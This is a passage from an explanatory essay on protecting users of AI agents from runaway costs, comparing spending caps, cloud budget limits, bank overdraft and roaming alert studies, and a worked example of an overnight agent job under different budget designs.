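A spending cap is worth having if it causes fewer than L ÷ H needless halts for every runaway job it stops, where L is the dollars a runaway would lose without the cap and H is the harm in dollars from each needless halt. For a hobbyist who would lose $6,500 to a runaway and $20 worth of time to a halt, the threshold is 325 needless halts. For a shop that would lose the same amount to a runaway but $5,000 in sales to a halt, it is 1.3. A default cap therefore suits the hobbyist well, while the shop has good reason to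 choose a high cap or none.

Joan is usually like the hobbyist, but a badly timed halt could leave her with flights and no hotel. The software can avoid much of this harm by treating linked purchases as one. Before buying the flights, it would check that enough of the $2,400 would be left for a hotel. If not, it would ask her while she could still change her mind about both.

The argument for a default cap is also stronger for nonexperts than for developers. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* describes three barriers to secure settings: people don't know about a risk, can't find out what to do about it, or lack the computer skills to do it. Any of these can prevent a user from finding a cap and switching it on. A default cap avoids all three barriers, although the user still needs to understand the message when her agent stops.

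Cloud companies have begun to offer real caps. In September 2026, AWS announced a monthly spend limit that pauses a project for the rest of the month, though only some customers have it so far. Google Cloud's Spend Caps, launched in July, apply to particular services within a project. Customers have to set both themselves, so neither is the default that Willison wants.

| Limit | In place without the user's doing anything? | What happens when it is reached | Weakness |
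|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Budgets | No | AWS sends an alert or takes an action chosen beforehand | The figures can be a day old |
| AWS spend limit | No | The project pauses for that month | Limited release |
| Google Cloud Spend Caps | No | Google caps spending on the chosen services | Covers only those services |
| Allowance for Codex on a ChatGPT plan | Yes | Codex tells the user to buy credits or wait for a reset date | Doesn't cover services billed separately |
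| Prepaid balance with automatic refill | No, the refill removes it | The provider charges the card and work continues | Stops nothing |

Ordinary users of consumer agents are better protected against running costs than this list of bills might suggest, because the allowance in a consumer plan is a hard cap that nobody has to set. In *GPT-5.6*, a Codex user describes a session on 29 July that used up a whole allowance and produced nothing, which is a much smaller loss than $6,531.

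The protection no longer holds if the agent or the provider can charge a card. A token allowance doesn't limit what the agent buys. Even with ChatGPT Wallet's check on each purchase, a series of reasonable-looking payments could add up to more than Joan meant to spend. She also needs a limit on total spending for the trip, which the payment system has to enforce.

### Overdraft alerts

Nobody appears to have run a trial of spending alerts for agents. The closest evidence comes from banks and phone companies, whose customers are ordinary people spending their own money while thinking about something else.

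British banks have tested several designs for overdrafts, which occur when a customer spends more than the account holds. An overdraft is "arranged" if the bank agreed to it beforehand and "unarranged" if it didn't, and unarranged ones used to carry high charges. *Message Received?* (Hunt, Kelly and Garavito, 2015) compared customers who had signed up for text alerts or a banking app with those who hadn't. *Sending Out an SMS* (Grubb, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reported large field experiments in which banks enrolled customers in text alerts automatically.

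| Design | Effect on charges |
|---|---|
| Annual summary of charges | No effect found |
| Text alerts or a banking app, if the customer signed up | Unarranged overdraft charges 5% to 8% lower, or 24% lower with both |
| Automatic alerts when a charge was imminent | Charges for unarranged overdrafts and refused payments 17% to 19% lower; arranged overdraft charges 4% to 8% lower |
| Early warnings in addition to those alerts | No statistically reliable further reduction |

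The automatic alerts provide the best estimate, because customers who sign up for alerts may already be more careful. Reducing charges by almost a fifth is worthwhile for a text message that costs next to nothing. But more than half of the overdrafts before the experiments were avoidable, since the customers had cheaper money available in savings or on a credit card. The alerts achieved less than half of that possible saving.

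The alerts worked when customers could still avoid the charge. An agent's tokens can't be recovered once it uses them, so a text at the same stage would come too late unless the agent paused. The usual alert at 80% of a budget is more like the early warnings, whose extra benefit was too uncertain to measure. The experiments don't rule out a useful benefit, but designers have little reason to rely on one.

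The wording of a message can even increase spending. In an experiment described in *Unshrouding* (2018), by Alan, Cemalcilar and colleagues, a Turkish bank sent customers different messages about overdrafts. Customers told that overdrafts were available, with no mention of the price, used them more. Those offered a large discount on the interest used them less, apparently because the offer reminded them that overdrafts cost money. Neither effect lasted long after the messages stopped.

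When the Codex developer reached the plan's limit, the message showed where to buy more credits but not the price. If agent users react like the bank's customers, some will buy credits they would have refused if they had seen "$40 more, for a job that has already used $60".

### Phone bills and roaming

Alerts can also change what companies charge. In 2011 American phone companies agreed to notify customers who were approaching or had exceeded their monthly allowance, to prevent "bill shock". *Cellular Service Demand* (Grubb and Osborne, 2015) used students' phone bills from the early 2000s to predict the effect. The students didn't keep track of their past calls, so alerts would have told them something new. They also underestimated how much they would call and how much their calling would vary from month to month. These mistakes cost the average student $42 a year.

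Grubb and Osborne nevertheless predicted, using an economic model, that the alerts would leave the average customer $33 a year worse off. Companies would raise monthly fees to replace the income they lost from people who exceeded their allowances. The prediction depends on how companies set prices. *Consumer Inattention and Bill-Shock Regulation*, a theoretical paper Grubb published the same year, concluded that alerts can protect customers who underestimate their own use, but can do harm in fairly competitive markets when customers judge their use correctly on average.

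Whether agent companies would reprice in this way depends on who pays for the waste. A company that sells extra credits at a profit earns money from a runaway job and might raise its subscription price if caps removed that income. A company that charges a flat fee pays for the wasted computing itself, so a cap that stops a useless search could save the company money and the user some of their allowance.

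Since July 2010, the European Union has required phone companies to apply a hard limit to mobile data used abroad. The limit is about €50 a month before tax unless the customer has chosen another. Companies must warn the customer at 80% of the limit. When the customer reaches it, they must explain how to continue and what it will cost, then cut off the data unless the customer asks for more, so a traveller who ignores both messages loses her connection instead of getting a bill for thousands of euros.

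This is the nearest existing model for a consumer agent, because it combines an alert with a cap that the customer can lift. It is less useful as evidence of an effect, because the limit applied to everyone at once while the EU was also forcing roaming prices down, leaving no clean comparison group. It also had the same weakness as AWS's budgets. When the EU extended the limit to travel elsewhere in the world, it exempted countries where the local network didn't let the customer's phone company monitor usage in real time.

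A default can fail if the company has a reason to talk people out of it. Since 2010 American banks may not charge for overdrafts on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card payments unless the customer has agreed in advance, so in practice the default is that the bank declines the payment. The law professor Lauren Willis argued in *When Nudges Fail* (2013) that banks undermined this default by marketing overdrafts heavily, and that the customers who overdrew most often were especially likely to agree. Willison's tick-box would face the same pressure wherever a provider profits from uncapped use. A company could resist that pressure by letting people raise the cap but not remove it.

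### One night with a $50 budget

Suppose Joan starts a large job at 11 p.m., with a budget of $50 for running the agent, and sleeps until 7 a.m. The agent spends $2 in the first hour, and its sub-agents keep starting others, so spending doubles every hour: $4 in the second hour, $8 in the third and so on. After n hours the total is:

2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2

After eight hours that comes to $510. The table assumes that spending is steady within each hour and that Joan stops the job as soon as she wakes up.

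| Design | What happens | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| No alert or limit | The agent works all night | $510 |
| Email at 80% of the budget | The email arrives at 3:19 and Joan reads it at 7:00 | $510 |
| Checkpoint at 50% | The agent stops at 2:41 and waits for her | $25 |
| Hard cap at 100% | Software halts the job at 3:38 | $50 |
| Hard cap based on figures an hour old | Software halts the job at 4:38 | $102 |

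The email makes no difference to the bill because Joan is asleep when it arrives. If she had been awake and stopped the job ten minutes later, she would have paid about $45, so the alert comes early enough for someone who is watching. But it comes only 19 minutes before the budget is gone. If she sleeps an hour longer, the bill rises to $1,022.

The checkpoint produces the smallest bill, but it is a poor choice for a worthwhile job that needs $45. The agent would stop at $25 and wait more than four hours for permission to spend money that Joan had already budgeted. Under the hard cap, it would finish at 3:28. A worthwhile job that needs $60 would reach the cap 19 minutes before the end, so the software should save the unfinished work and let her add $10 in the morning.

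If spending had stayed at $2 an hour, the whole night would have cost $16. Neither the checkpoint nor the cap would have interrupted the job, and Joan wouldn't have received an email.
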